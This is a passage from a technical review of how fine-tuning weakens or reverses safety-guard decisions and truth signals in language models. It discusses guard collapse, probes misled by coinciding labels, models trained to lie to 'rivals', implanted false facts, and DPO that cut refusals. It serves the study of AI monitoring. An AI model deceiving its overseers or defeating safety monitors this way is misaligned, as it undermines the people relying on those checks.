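### One collapse, one weakening and one failed decision

The table gives the results at the last layer. "Refusals" is the share of 20 harmful prompts that the guard explicitly declined, and "distance" is the gap between the two average activations.

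| Guard | Refusals | Fisher score | Distance | CKA after | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85% → 0% | 0.68 → 0.00 | 12.19 → 0.00 | 0.00 | Collapse, if the activations are valid |
| Llama Guard 3 | 5% → 15% | 0.62 → 0.47 | 12.34 → 9.97 | 0.83 | Weakening |
| WildGuard | 35% → 5% | 0.97 → 1.01 | 11.03 → 7.94 | 0.83 | Decision failed, separation intact |

None of these results shows a reversal. In Granite Guardian, the zeros rule one out at that layer, because a reversed signal would still leave a distance between the classes. There is no evidence of a reversal in the other two guards, but only a signed measure, such as a frozen probe, could rule it out.

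In Llama Guard 3, the two averages moved 19% closer together while the spread grew by about 7%. In WildGuard, they moved 28% closer, but the spread shrank by 31%, so the classes remained just as distinct relative to their spread. Hossain and colleagues cite the shorter distance as a sign of erosion, but conclude from the Fisher score that the fault lies in the decision step above the representation.

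The second reading needs refining because the LoRA training did not change the output weights, which are the only weights after the last layer. The activations must therefore have moved to where those weights produce different words. They moved far, as the cosine similarity between old and new activations was only 0.30. WildGuard's case resembles the rotation described earlier.

### What the refusal test counted

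Hossain and colleagues scored refusals by searching the outputs for keywords. This suits chat models better than guards, which label a prompt "unsafe" rather than refuse it. Of 20 prompts, the original Llama Guard 3 was scored as refusing one and giving an "ambiguous" output for 18. But Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that the same guard flags 94% of bluntly worded harmful requests, and WildGuard 99%, at cut-offs that flag only 1% of ordinary prompts. The keyword test probably missed most of the guards' verdicts.

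The sample is also tiny. WildGuard's drop from 35% to 5% is a change from seven prompts to one, with 95% intervals of 18–57% and 1–24%. Llama Guard 3's refusals rose by two prompts.

A second test ran WildGuard on four public collections of harmful requests, with Llama Guard 3 judging its outputs. The share judged to be successful attacks rose from 9.2% to 17.1%, which is better evidence than the first test that its behaviour changed. But the guard was still being used as a chatbot, and neither test included harmless requests, so they could not show whether it had started flagging harmless text.

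The geometric measures are also based on few prompts. The set of 40 harmful prompts contains 38 distinct ones, and the set of 40 benign prompts contains 20. The benign prompts are factual questions, while the harmful ones concern topics such as ransomware, counterfeiting and doxxing, so some of the measured separation may come from topic or type of request rather than harmfulness.

### Did Granite Guardian collapse or break?

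After fine-tuning, Granite Guardian's Fisher score, distance between classes, CKA, and cosine similarity between old and new activations were all exactly 0.00. The CKA value is the strangest because, with 64 prompts and thousands of dimensions, the usual formula gives a value above 0.9 even for two unrelated sets of random noise. A model that had only lost the distinction between harmful and benign text should still score well above zero, because questions about history and cooking would still produce different activations.

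CKA falls to zero if every prompt produces the same activation. If all the activations were zero, the other three measures would also be zero, and the reported movement of the activations, 48.64, would be the length of the part of the original activations that the measure covers. A numerical fault could produce all-zero activations, for example if the model returned undefined values and the analysis code replaced them with zeros. The published heat map appears to support this possibility, since it shows movement for all four layers of the repaired model but only the last layer of the fine-tuned one.

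In the published version, Hossain and colleagues also plot the last layer and report that the distance between the class averages fell from 20.39 to 0.04. This small but nonzero distance is evidence against the model producing only zeros. However, the plot evidently uses a different scale from the table, so the two are hard to reconcile.

Hossain and colleagues attribute the collapse to specialisation. They argue that a guard model's knowledge of harm is concentrated in a few directions, which makes the model efficient but brittle. They report that 77% of the movement in Granite Guardian's activations fell within the directions they had identified as relevant to safety, compared with 51% in Llama Guard 3 and 65% in WildGuard. However, if the new activations were zeros, the 77% measures only where the original activations lay. Granite Guardian's outputs were all ambiguous, with no refusals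 or harmful answers, which is equally consistent with a broken model. Testing the model on any ordinary task, or repeating the training run, would help to show which explanation is right.

### Holding the activations in place

The proposed repair, Fisher-Weighted Safety Subspace Regularization, adds a penalty to the training loss. For each of the monitored layers it computes

‖ f ⊙ U(a − a₀) ‖²

and averages over the harmful and benign test prompts. Here a₀ is a prompt's activation in the original guard and a its current activation. U picks out 32 directions in which the activations vary, with extra weight on the difference between harmful and benign, and f multiplies each direction by its own weight (⊙ means entry by entry). Directions with larger activations get larger weights. The whole penalty becomes stronger when it conflicts with the main training task.

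With the penalty, Granite Guardian refused 75% of the harmful prompts and had a Fisher score of 0.55 and a CKA of 0.98. The Fisher score reached 0.54 in Llama Guard 3 and 1.08 in WildGuard. But the penalty trains the model to preserve its activations on the same prompts used to compute these scores, so good scores partly follow from the training objective. In Granite Guardian, the penalty may only have kept training from breaking down. The extent of the recovery is also unclear, because the distance between classes returned to 93% of its original value according to the table but only 14% according to the plot.

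The best evidence for the repair comes from the public collections of harmful requests, where the attack success rate against WildGuard fell to 3.6%, below the original 9.2%. A guard that declined every request would do even better on that test, so judging the repair also requires knowing how often the repaired WildGuard declines harmless requests.

### Guards with known error rates on both classes

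A safety classifier's recall is the share of harmful texts it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless texts it flags. Recall minus the false-alarm rate is positive for a working classifier, about zero if it can no longer tell the two kinds of text apart, and negative if its labels have reversed. Several recent studies report both rates, but they trained on labelled examples, not on unrelated harmless data. *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents* (2025) trained models on unrelated tasks and, in one setting, found a large drop in their ability to label harmful responses, but it reports only overall accuracy.

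The table combines the results of Karne with those of Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*.

| Guard and training data | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, before | 76.3% | 4.7% | +71.6 |
| Llama Guard 3, 480 labelled items | 82.5% | 7.5% | +75.1 |
| Qwen3Guard, before | 23.8% | 0.4% | +23.4 |
| Qwen3Guard, harmful and ordinary requests | 42.2% | 13.7% | +28.5 |
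| Qwen3Guard, the same plus harmless lookalikes | 3.5% | 9.6% | −6.1 |
| Qwen3Guard, both classes in three wordings | 88.9% | 9.4% | +79.5 |

Sandoval and Topcu's fine-tuning made Llama Guard 3 flag more text, both harmful and benign. Under the bell-curve formula given earlier, the separation d′ between the classes was 2.39 before training and 2.38 after, so the change was almost purely a threshold shift, though this is inferred from two rates rather than the full set of scores. Frozen probes showed the same pattern in chat models that had stopped refusing, and *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) also describes it after model updates.

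Other guards have also flagged too much harmless text after fine-tuning. In *Reflect-Guard* (2026), training Llama Guard on 1,000 examples with written reasoning gave it high recall but lowered its precision, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, by 9.8 points. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports that small fine-tuned classifiers often flagged harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, and that their accuracy on data similar to their training set did not reveal this problem.

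The fifth row of Karne's table looks like a reversal. After the safety classifier Qwen3Guard was trained on 450 harmful requests, 1,350 ordinary prompts and 1,350 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, it flagged harmless texts more often than harmful ones, by 6.1 points (95% interval roughly 1 to 11).

However, the two sets of test prompts differ in wording as well as harm. The harmful set has 105 requests that only hint at their aim, while the harmless prompts come from XSTest and contain alarming words. When Karne tested the same guard on harmless requests with indirect wording, it flagged 0.0% of them, compared with 3.5% of the indirect harmful ones. The guard therefore still flagged harmful requests more often when the wording was matched, but only slightly. It also flagged an average of 33% of the requests in 24 other harmful test sets and 0.4% of ordinary prompts.

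Training changed how the guard treated style. The harmless lookalikes were mostly indirect requests on sensitive subjects, so the guard learned to treat indirect wording as safe, but it still counted alarming words as evidence of harm. Karne avoided most of this by using indirect, direct and blunt wording for both harmful and harmless requests. The last row shows the results.

Deliberately training a model to change its labels is surprisingly hard. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) used two chat models as moderators that marked medical claims and abusive posts for removal or approval. They then fine-tuned the models on labels from a more permissive or a stricter policy. This changed only 12% to 64% of the decisions that conflicted with the new policy. In six of the eight runs, fine-tuning changed fewer decisions than stating the new policy in the prompt, although three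 runs had only about 500 training examples instead of the planned 1,500. The policies moved the boundary between removal and approval but never swapped the two labels, so these experiments did not test the effect of training a guard on fully swapped labels.

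## Truth and correctness signals that changed sign

Researchers have applied the same measurements to true and false statements, and to right and wrong answers. Truth and correctness are easier to judge than harm because they can be checked against an answer key. The results include a clear sign change after SFT, facts that continued training overwrote, and a clear false alarm, in which a probe scored almost zero although the activations still encoded the truth.

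### Confidence that came to mark wrong answers

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, looked for a signal in the token probabilities that would show whether the answer was right. For each response, they computed the average log-probability per token and the share of tokens above that average. They treated a high share as a sign of confidence, but it doesn't measure the model's overall confidence because the average is specific to each response.

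Zeng and colleagues started with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good answers it generates). They then used SFT to train each model to imitate shortened reasoning texts from either Phi-4-Reasoning or a larger Qwen3 model, a method called distillation. They tested all the models on 1,288 mathematics problems.

| Model | Accuracy | Share, right answers | Share, wrong answers | Correlation with being right |
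|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 77.1% | 0.784 | 0.762 | +0.307 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 72.5% | 0.790 | 0.774 | +0.254 |
| Qwen3-4B, Phi-4 texts | 37.6% | 0.810 | 0.891 | −0.404 |
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen3 texts | 26.2% | 0.800 | 0.878 | −0.464 |
| Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 texts | 39.1% | 0.789 | 0.883 | −0.525 |
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3 texts | 31.8% | 0.782 | 0.852 | −0.422 |

If each correlation uses all 1,288 problems, its 95% confidence interval is about ±0.05, so the sign change is far larger than the noise in every run. Right answers scored about the same as before. The reversal came from the wrong answers, whose share rose from about 0.77 to between 0.85 and 0.89.

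Zeng and colleagues attribute this to repetition. After the fine-tuning, many wrong answers were loops that ran until they hit the 8,192-token limit. In one, the model wrote "6.25 − 0.25" 286 times. Each token in a loop is easy to predict from the previous round, so its log-probability is close to zero. For example, if a response has 1,000 ordinary tokens averaging −0.4 and then 7,000 loop tokens at −0.01, the average is −0.06. Every loop token is above that average, so the share of above-average tokens is at least 0.875. In the wrong answers they inspected, unbroken runs of above-average tokens reached 7,000 to 7,800 tokens, compared with 74 to 545 in right answers. Longer responses had lower shares before the fine-tuning and higher shares after it, when length and share had correlations of +0.49 to +0.87.

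They trace the loops to the training texts, which they had shortened by deleting stretches of low-probability tokens. This removed more than 90% of phrases such as "Wait" and "Actually". A model trained on examples without corrections may not learn to abandon a bad line of reasoning. This explanation is plausible, but all four runs used shortened texts, so they can't show whether SFT on complete reasoning would also have reversed the signal.

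The reversal affects anyone who uses the share to pick out good answers, and Zeng and colleagues recommend checking its sign before using it in a reward. But each model wrote its own answers, so the texts differed before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have changed what wrong answers look like without changing how the model scores any given text. Scoring one fixed set of right and wrong solutions with both versions of each model would show whether the scoring itself changed.

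### False facts learned by repetition

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, did compare fixed answers. They took 52 well-known facts and gave each a plausible false alternative, such as "tiger" instead of "cheetah" for the fastest animal. They wrote both versions into encyclopedia entries, news items, forum posts and other styles, then continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) on these texts. Continued pretraining uses nearly the same loss as SFT on example replies, since both raise the likelihood of the training text.

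Their measure is the log-likelihood of the true answer minus that of the false one, so a negative value means the model favours the false answer. Under the harmful-minus-benign convention, the same preference would give a positive value. They also sum log-probabilities without dividing by length, although most of their answers are a single token.

The table shows how the results depended on the share of false text. The last column covers the 3-billion-parameter model at its final layer and compares only the first token of each answer.

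| False share of training text | Questions answered with the falsehood | True minus false, average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 27–33% | −1.5 |
| 90% | over 55% | −4.5 |
| 100% | over 55%, up to 64% | −7.3 |

The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for the range from 50% to 100%, but its results support that figure only at 90% and above. The percentages also seem to describe written answers rather than likelihoods. Another 25–35% of cases counted as ambiguous, a category that Churina and colleagues define only for written answers.

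The last column gives the best evidence on likelihoods. With 52 facts and a standard deviation of about 6, the interval for the fully false text is roughly −8.9 to −5.7, a clear preference for falsehoods. The starting point is less clear, because the earliest checkpoint in this analysis had already had 100 training steps on false text. Its average was +0.5, too close to zero to establish a preference for the truth. That the average reversed is therefore an inference, though a safe one if the model knew most of these facts before fine-tuning. The change is clearer for individual facts, such as the cheetah question, where the difference went from +4.5 to −11.5.

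Churina and colleagues place the damage in layers 25 to 36 of that model's 36. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output weights to the activations of an earlier layer, as if the network ended there. In the cheetah example, the true answer led until about layer 28. However, the average difference in the middle layers was near zero even early in training, so the lens may be unable to read the facts there. In their other test, they replaced activations at the end of the prompt with those of a clean model. This restored up to 56.8% of the overwritten facts, mostly when they replaced late layers. Late layers would be expected to show this effect wherever the change began, because replacing an activation near the output also replaces the result of everything before it.

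A model can learn falsehoods without reversing its distinction between true and false. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tested something close to this. They fine-tuned 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 invented documents that presupposed one false fact. They then translated middle-layer activations into words and counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared while the model discussed a fact. The count was about as low for the false fact a model had learned as for true facts, but it stayed high for other false facts, so the distinction had collapsed only for the learned fact. The count can miss disbelief that takes another form, but the result suggests that training on false text mostly changes which claims a model treats as true.

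### How a probe scored 0.006 with the truth still readable

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a reading can be almost perfectly inverted even though the information it was meant to detect is still all there. In a simple game, a model's instructions contain a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a speaker who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

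Suppose we train a probe to read the true bit, using only conversations with allies because the model is honest with them. The table shows what two possible probes would do.

| Speaker | True bit | Answer the model should give | Probe that reads the truth | Probe that reads the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | high | high |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | low | low |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | high | low |
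| Rival | 0 | 1 | low | high |

In the ally rows, the true bit and the required answer are always equal, so the training data can't determine which of them the probe learns to read. A probe that reads either one passes any test on new ally conversations. With rivals, the two labels are always opposite, so a probe that reads the required answer ranks every pair in the wrong order for truth. If a probe's AUROC for truth on the rival rows is a, its AUROC for the required answer is exactly 1 − a.

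Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied in every test conversation with a rival. The prompt assigned random letters to 0 and 1 each time, so a probe couldn't succeed by reading which letter the model was about to write. At the final layer, probes trained on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival conversations across three training runs, which is equivalent to 0.994 for the required answer. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 for truth on the same activations.

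A probe could therefore still read the truth, but the comparison has limits. The mixed training data had about twice as many examples and included labelled lies, which a developer won't have for a model that nobody has caught lying. The prompt also stated the bit, so the successful probe may have read a retained copy of the prompt. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. A probe trained on mixed data again reached 1.000, but only from about layer 24 instead of layer 4, and none of the models in that version lied reliably.

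A probe can invert when labels coincide, but it doesn't always. In the models whose final-layer probes inverted, ally-trained probes classified the truth perfectly at some earlier layers. Two other models had learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and their ally-trained probes had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. The inversion seems to occur mainly in late layers, just before the model produces an answer.

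### Checking for a false reversal

So a low AUROC after fine-tuning could come from a real reversal or from a probe that never measured the intended property. The game suggests a way to tell which.

Testing a probe on new examples of the kind it was trained on can help distinguish a general reversal from a coincidence of labels. A general reversal should invert the probe's results on these examples too. If two labels merely coincided in the training data, the probe will still classify such examples correctly and fail only where the labels differ. In Jayabahu's tests of Llama-3.1-8B, one probe classified held-out ally conversations with 100% accuracy but had an AUROC of 0.080 on rivals. This pattern suggests that the signal was misidentified.

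The next step is to train a new probe on data in which the suspected labels do not always match, ideally with the same number of examples as before. This probe is then applied unchanged to the model before and after fine-tuning, with AUROC measured separately for each kind of example. If the AUROC falls from well above 0.5 to well below it for both kinds, the signal has reversed. If only the original probe inverts, its training data are the likely cause.

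Refitting a probe can create an apparent reversal, so it matters to use one frozen probe. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals, without changing its weights. Probes refitted on the ally conversations for each wording had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on the rival conversations, while one frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For the wording that gave 0.080, the frozen probe had an AUROC of 0.986 on the same conversations. Refitting normally hides a reversal, but here it produced a false one because the labels matched in the training data and were opposite in the test data.

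A frozen probe can also mislead. Jayabahu trained one on the version that stated the bit, and it fell to 0.282 when the model had to infer the bit, although refitted probes reached 1.000. The test texts should therefore involve the same task as the training texts, with only the confusing label varied.

Harm probes have the same problem. In a well-behaved chat model, "this request is harmful" and "the model is about to refuse" are nearly the same label. After harmful fine-tuning, the model complies with almost everything, so a probe that detected only upcoming refusal should fall to about 0.5. It would fall below 0.5 if the model refused harmless requests more often than harmful ones. The frozen probes in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* did neither, so they must have detected more than upcoming refusal.

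Fine-tuning can also teach a model to base its answers on a correlation that holds only for some kinds of text. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, added 2,000 correctly labelled examples to a fine-tuning set, each asking whether a person or an AI had written a news text. The resulting model answered more accurately on newspaper and textbook passages, but it tended to label human chat messages as AI-written and AI messages as human-written. Its answers on the chats followed the outputs of a probe that Laubrock had trained on news texts in the original model. Apparently, the features that indicate AI writing in news indicate human writing in chats, so they misled the model much as indirect wording misled Karne's guard model.

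Every label in that experiment was correct, so a sign error on one kind of text doesn't require false or harmful training data. But the experiment isn't a clean case of reversal, because many of the models Laubrock tested already ranked texts the wrong way round before seeing any such examples.

### Ordinary post-training kept the truth direction

Post-training covers the stages after pretraining, such as SFT and DPO, that turn a model into an assistant. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that it preserves the sign of the truth signal, in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with a version fine-tuned by SFT on a large instruction collection and with Meta's finished chat model. They computed a truth direction by subtracting averages, as was done for harm, using five sets of statements on subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical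 symbols, and tested it on a sixth.

The base model's probe, applied unchanged to the SFT model, differed in accuracy from a refitted probe by −0.4 to +2.2 percentage points. For the chat model, the range was −2.3 to +3.8. Every transferred probe was at least 77.7% accurate, so none came close to a reversal. These accuracies were measured at a fixed cut-off, so they also rule out a large threshold shift like the one that made frozen harm probes inaccurate.

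The direction also kept its effect on the answers. Adding it to the activations pushes a model from "false" towards "true", and subtracting it does the opposite. Du and colleagues found that the base model's direction achieved 66–92% of the possible shift in probability in the SFT and chat models, within four points of what each model's own direction achieved. If fine-tuning had reversed the direction's role, the same intervention would have moved the answers in the opposite direction.

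Chat training evidently built refusal largely anew, whereas it reused the base model's distinction between true and false. Removing the chat model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's refusal direction from the chat model left them at 95%.

Laubrock found that post-training can even improve how models use this distinction. In every model tested, probes could classify negated statements as true or false almost perfectly, but several base models didn't use that information in their answers until after post-training. Answers can therefore get better or worse while probes can still read the truth from the model.

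These models had learned from mostly sensible examples, so their results don't show what SFT on wrong answers would do. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned one copy of each of five models on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones. Before fine-tuning, probes separated the correct and incorrect examples with a best AUROC of 0.72 to 0.84, depending on the model. After fine-tuning, probes separated the activations of the two copies with an AUROC of at least 0.9997.

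A control experiment undermines the reading of this result as a much stronger truth signal. Zolfaghari fine-tuned pairs of copies on random data unrelated to correctness, and probes still separated them with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer. Any two LoRA adapters leave distinct traces, and the wrong answers all came from the copy trained on wrong answers, so a probe could separate right from wrong answers by identifying the copy. The probe directions from the two experiments had little overlap, which suggests that the adapter's trace wasn't the whole signal. But on paraphrased questions the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, so the probes had learned little about correctness that carried over to new wording.

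The experiment shows that training on wrong answers doesn't necessarily make two conditions harder to separate. We can't tell from it whether the truth direction kept its sign, because Zolfaghari fitted new probes after the training. A simple way to find out would be to train a truth probe on the original model, freeze it, and use it to score true and false statements in the copy that learned wrong answers.

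### Sign changes without any training

A model's answers can reverse when only the prompt changes. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) instructed chat models to be either honest or deceptive when judging whether statements were true or false. On simple affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 97% under the honest instruction to 10% under the deceptive one, and Gemma-2-9B's fell from 98% to 16%. Because there were only two possible answers, these drops mean that most answers reversed. The deceptive instruction had less effect on other models. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 99% to 60% and Gemma-2-2B from 95% to 49%, which is no better than guessing, while Mistral-7B still answered 92% of the statements correctly.

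Long and colleagues probed only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B. In both, they could read the answer the model was about to give from its activations under every instruction. When a model obeys an instruction to lie, its answers are mostly the truth reversed, so a probe that predicts them also predicts the truth once its sign is flipped. The truth was therefore still readable in these two models. However, Long and colleagues trained separate probes for each instruction, so their results can't show whether any one direction changed sign. Jayabahu tested this with a frozen probe for Llama-3.1-8B in the simpler game, and no wording inverted the probe.

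Fine-tuning can also make a model's internal truth signal depend on the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger trained another version of Qwen3-8B on documents about many facts, with each document's fact placed before it in a special tag. When they put a new false fact in the tag, the trained model's activations produced almost no words such as "false" or "wrong". With the same weights, the activations produced more of these words when the same kind of statement appeared in the prompt without the tag, though still fewer than the original model's.

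A before-and-after comparison is therefore valid only if both models receive exactly the same prompts, including any system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation). If researchers give the original and fine-tuned models different system prompts, they may attribute a sign change to training when the prompt alone caused it.

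## Why fine-tuning can change the sign

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the likelihood of its training texts, but it also changes the likelihood of every other text because they all depend on the same weights. Nothing in the training controls this side effect, so the margin between a harmful and a benign reply can move either way. The direction depends on what the training texts have in common with each reply.

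### The effect of one training step

Let θ be the list of weights in training, t a training text and η the learning rate, which sets the size of a step. One SFT step is

θ_new = θ + η · ∇log P(t)

The gradient ∇log P(t) has one entry per weight, the rate at which the log-likelihood of t grows as that weight increases. For a small step, the margin changes by roughly the inner product of its own gradient and the change in the weights (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up):

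Δm ≈ η · ∇m · ∇log P(t)

Since the margin is a difference between two per-token averages, this equals

η · [ (1/|h|) · ∇log P(h) · ∇log P(t) − (1/|b|) · ∇log P(b) · ∇log P(t) ]

The margin moves towards harm when the training text overlaps more with the harmful reply than with the benign one. This overlap includes everything the weights respond to, such as topic, formatting and tone as well as harmfulness. The margin doesn't appear in the formula, so under SFT a step across zero, such as from −0.1 to +0.1, is like any other step.

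Training on pairs works differently. When DPO prefers c over d, a step changes the weights by

η · β(1 − a) · ( ∇log P(c) − ∇log P(d) )

where a lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the model separates the pair better than the reference model does. The gap log P(c) − log P(d) then changes by ηβ(1 − a) times the squared length of the gradient difference, which can't be negative. DPO with the benign reply preferred therefore protects the gap on its own training pairs, as long as the steps are small. SFT on the same benign replies has no such term. It usually raises the harmful replies as well, and may raise them more.

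In practice, training averages over a batch of texts, and most optimisers rescale each weight's gradient. The inner product then becomes weighted, but the argument stays the same.

### A reversal caused by tone

A toy model with two features shows how this can go wrong. Each text has one value for harm and one for confident tone, and its probability is proportional to a fixed base rate times exp(w₁ · harm + w₂ · tone). The gradient of a text's log-likelihood is then its features minus the model's average features. Suppose the averages stay fixed at (0.1, 0.2) and each text is one token long, so that we can ignore length.

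The harmful text is (1, 1), harmful and confident. The benign text is (0, 0), neither. The training text is (0, 1), harmless but confident. Its gradient is

(0, 1) − (0.1, 0.2) = (−0.1, 0.8)

and the margin's gradient is (1, 1) − (0, 0) = (1, 1), since the averages cancel. Their inner product is 0.7, so each step moves the margin by 0.7η towards harm. With η = 0.5 and a starting margin of −1.0, the margin goes to −0.65, −0.30 and +0.05. It changes sign at the third step, although the training data contained nothing harmful.

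If we replace the benign text with one that matches the harmful text for tone, (0, 1), the margin's gradient becomes (1, 0), and each step moves the margin by 0.1η away from harm. If the weights start at (−1, 0), both margins start at −1.0. After three steps the weights are (−1.15, 1.2), so the unmatched margin is +0.05 and the matched one is −1.15. The weight on harm has become slightly more negative, while the weight on confidence has risen much more. The model now does favour the harmful text in the unmatched pair, but because of its style rather than its harmfulness.

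The table gives the change per step for three kinds of training text.

| Training text | Benign text (0, 0) | Benign text matched for tone (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and confident (1, 1) | +1.7η | +0.9η |
| Harmless and confident (0, 1) | +0.7η | −0.1η |
| Harmless and plain (0, 0) | −0.3η | −0.1η |

Only training on harmful text raises the margin on the matched pair. On the unmatched pair, nearly half of the effect of that training comes from tone. An experimenter who trained only on harmful text and tested only unmatched pairs would attribute the whole effect to harm.

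Even training on the benign half of a pair can favour the harmful half. Suppose the benign text has the vector (0, 1) and the harmful text has the vector (1, 2), which is twice as confident. Training on the benign text then moves the margin by 0.7η towards the harmful text.

Holding the averages fixed overstates how fast the margin changes. As the model assigns higher probability to confident text, each further training example moves the weights less. If we treat the two features as independent yes-or-no properties and update the averages after every step, the margin in the first example crosses zero at the fourth step instead of the third.

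### How learning one answer raises others

A real model has billions of weights and no labelled features, so the overlap between texts has to come from experiments. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, provide both a theory and measurements. They split the effect of one step on the next-token log-probabilities for another text into three factors:

Δ log π ≈ −η · A · K · G

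G is the model's prediction for the training text minus the correct answer, so it is large when the model gives that text a low probability. K measures how similarly the model processes the two texts, using inner products of gradients like the one above. A adjusts the result so the probabilities still add up to one. The theory assumes that the relative influence of one text on another stays fairly stable during training.

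Training a network on one example can also change its answers to similar examples. In a network that reads handwritten digits, training on an image of a 4 also raises the probability of the answer "4" for images of a 9, because the network represents the two digits similarly.

Language models behave similarly. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on the preferred answers from 5,000 preference pairs. Every 25 updates, they measured the likelihood of several other kinds of answer to 500 of the prompts. The preferred answers became more likely throughout. The rejected answers, which were not used in fine-tuning, also became slightly more likely at first, as did rephrasings of the preferred answers and even unrelated English sentences. These other texts all became less likely later. Ren and Sutherland attribute the fall to the fact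 that probabilities must sum to one. Once the model assigns high probability to the training answers, further training on them stops raising the probability of similar texts but still reduces the probability left for everything else. Random strings of words became less likely from the start, as expected for texts that share little with the training answers.

Fine-tuning on good replies can therefore make a harmful reply more likely at first and less likely later for reasons unrelated to harm, and the margin may change direction during the run.

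Preferred answers to other questions in the training set, by contrast, kept becoming more likely as replies to the wrong question, because the model was also training on them directly. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this explains some invented answers after SFT. It could also help harmful advice spread between subjects, since training on a harmful reply to one question also makes that reply more likely for other questions.

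They compared how strongly different kinds of answer influenced one another, and all the texts written by ChatGPT counted as very similar, however much their meanings differed. This is their most useful result for the style explanation. If one language model writes the harmful replies in a test and people write the benign ones, fine-tuning on any text by that model could push the margin towards harm. Puri and Prakash reduced this problem by having one model write both replies in each pair, which should cancel most of the authorship effect.

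Fine-tuning may also change the style of a model's output before its content. Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, found that models learn factual knowledge steadily but slowly during fine-tuning, and that this takes considerable capacity. A sign change after a short run on a few examples is therefore more likely to involve tone or format than a change in what the model represents as sound advice. This is an inference from results about facts in general.

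The theory is hardest to apply to long replies. From the second token on, the model's input includes the earlier tokens of the reply, so the similarity depends on two replies as well as two prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse too many harmless requests, uses the same decomposition but only for the first token. This restriction works better for refusals than for bad advice, which may begin with the same token as good advice.

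### Preference training that moved probability to the opposite answer

DPO trains the model to widen the gap in probability between the preferred and rejected replies in each training pair, but it doesn't control where the rest of the probability goes. If both replies become less likely, some other reply must become more likely.

Training a model to make one answer less likely can make its most likely answer even more likely. Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a small training step lowers the probability of the last one. The step changes the three logits in proportion to 0.7, 0.2 and −0.9. After normalisation, the log-probabilities change in proportion to +0.26, −0.24 and −1.34, so the second answer also becomes less likely and only the first becomes more likely. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. In their DPO runs, the log-likelihood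 of a reply made of the model's own most likely tokens rose from −113 to −63, while most other replies became less likely.

This one-step account does not explain why the squeeze persists in practice. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that extends the theory, notes that the squeeze cancels out when training raises the probability of one answer and lowers that of another in exactly the same context. The proposed reason it persists is that two replies share a context only until they first differ. After that, the upward and downward pushes apply to different inputs and cancel less and less.

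In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied cases in which training shifted probability to an answer with the opposite meaning. They define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-likelihood of the preferred replies while the preference loss improves. In their simplest experiment, they trained a model with DPO on a single prompt with two one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

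This can happen because of the geometry of the output weights. Each token has its own list of output weights, and its logit is the inner product of that list with the last activation. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the activation in the direction of the "No" weights minus the "Never" weights. In an invented example, the weights are (2, 1) for "No", (3, 0) for "Never" and (−2, 1) for "Yes", where the first number represents negation. The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 1), and moving the activation in that direction changes the three logits in proportion to −1, −3 and +3. "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both. The negation that "No" and "Never" share cancels in the subtraction, and in this example the remaining difference points away from negation.

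The same thing happened with refusals. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two responses to every prompt in a set of unsafe prompts, then trained them with DPO to prefer refusals over compliant answers. When both responses refused or both complied, a reward model picked the preferred one. Both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts.

| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
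|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts. Rates for new prompts fell by similar amounts, so training intended only to increase refusals reduced them on both.

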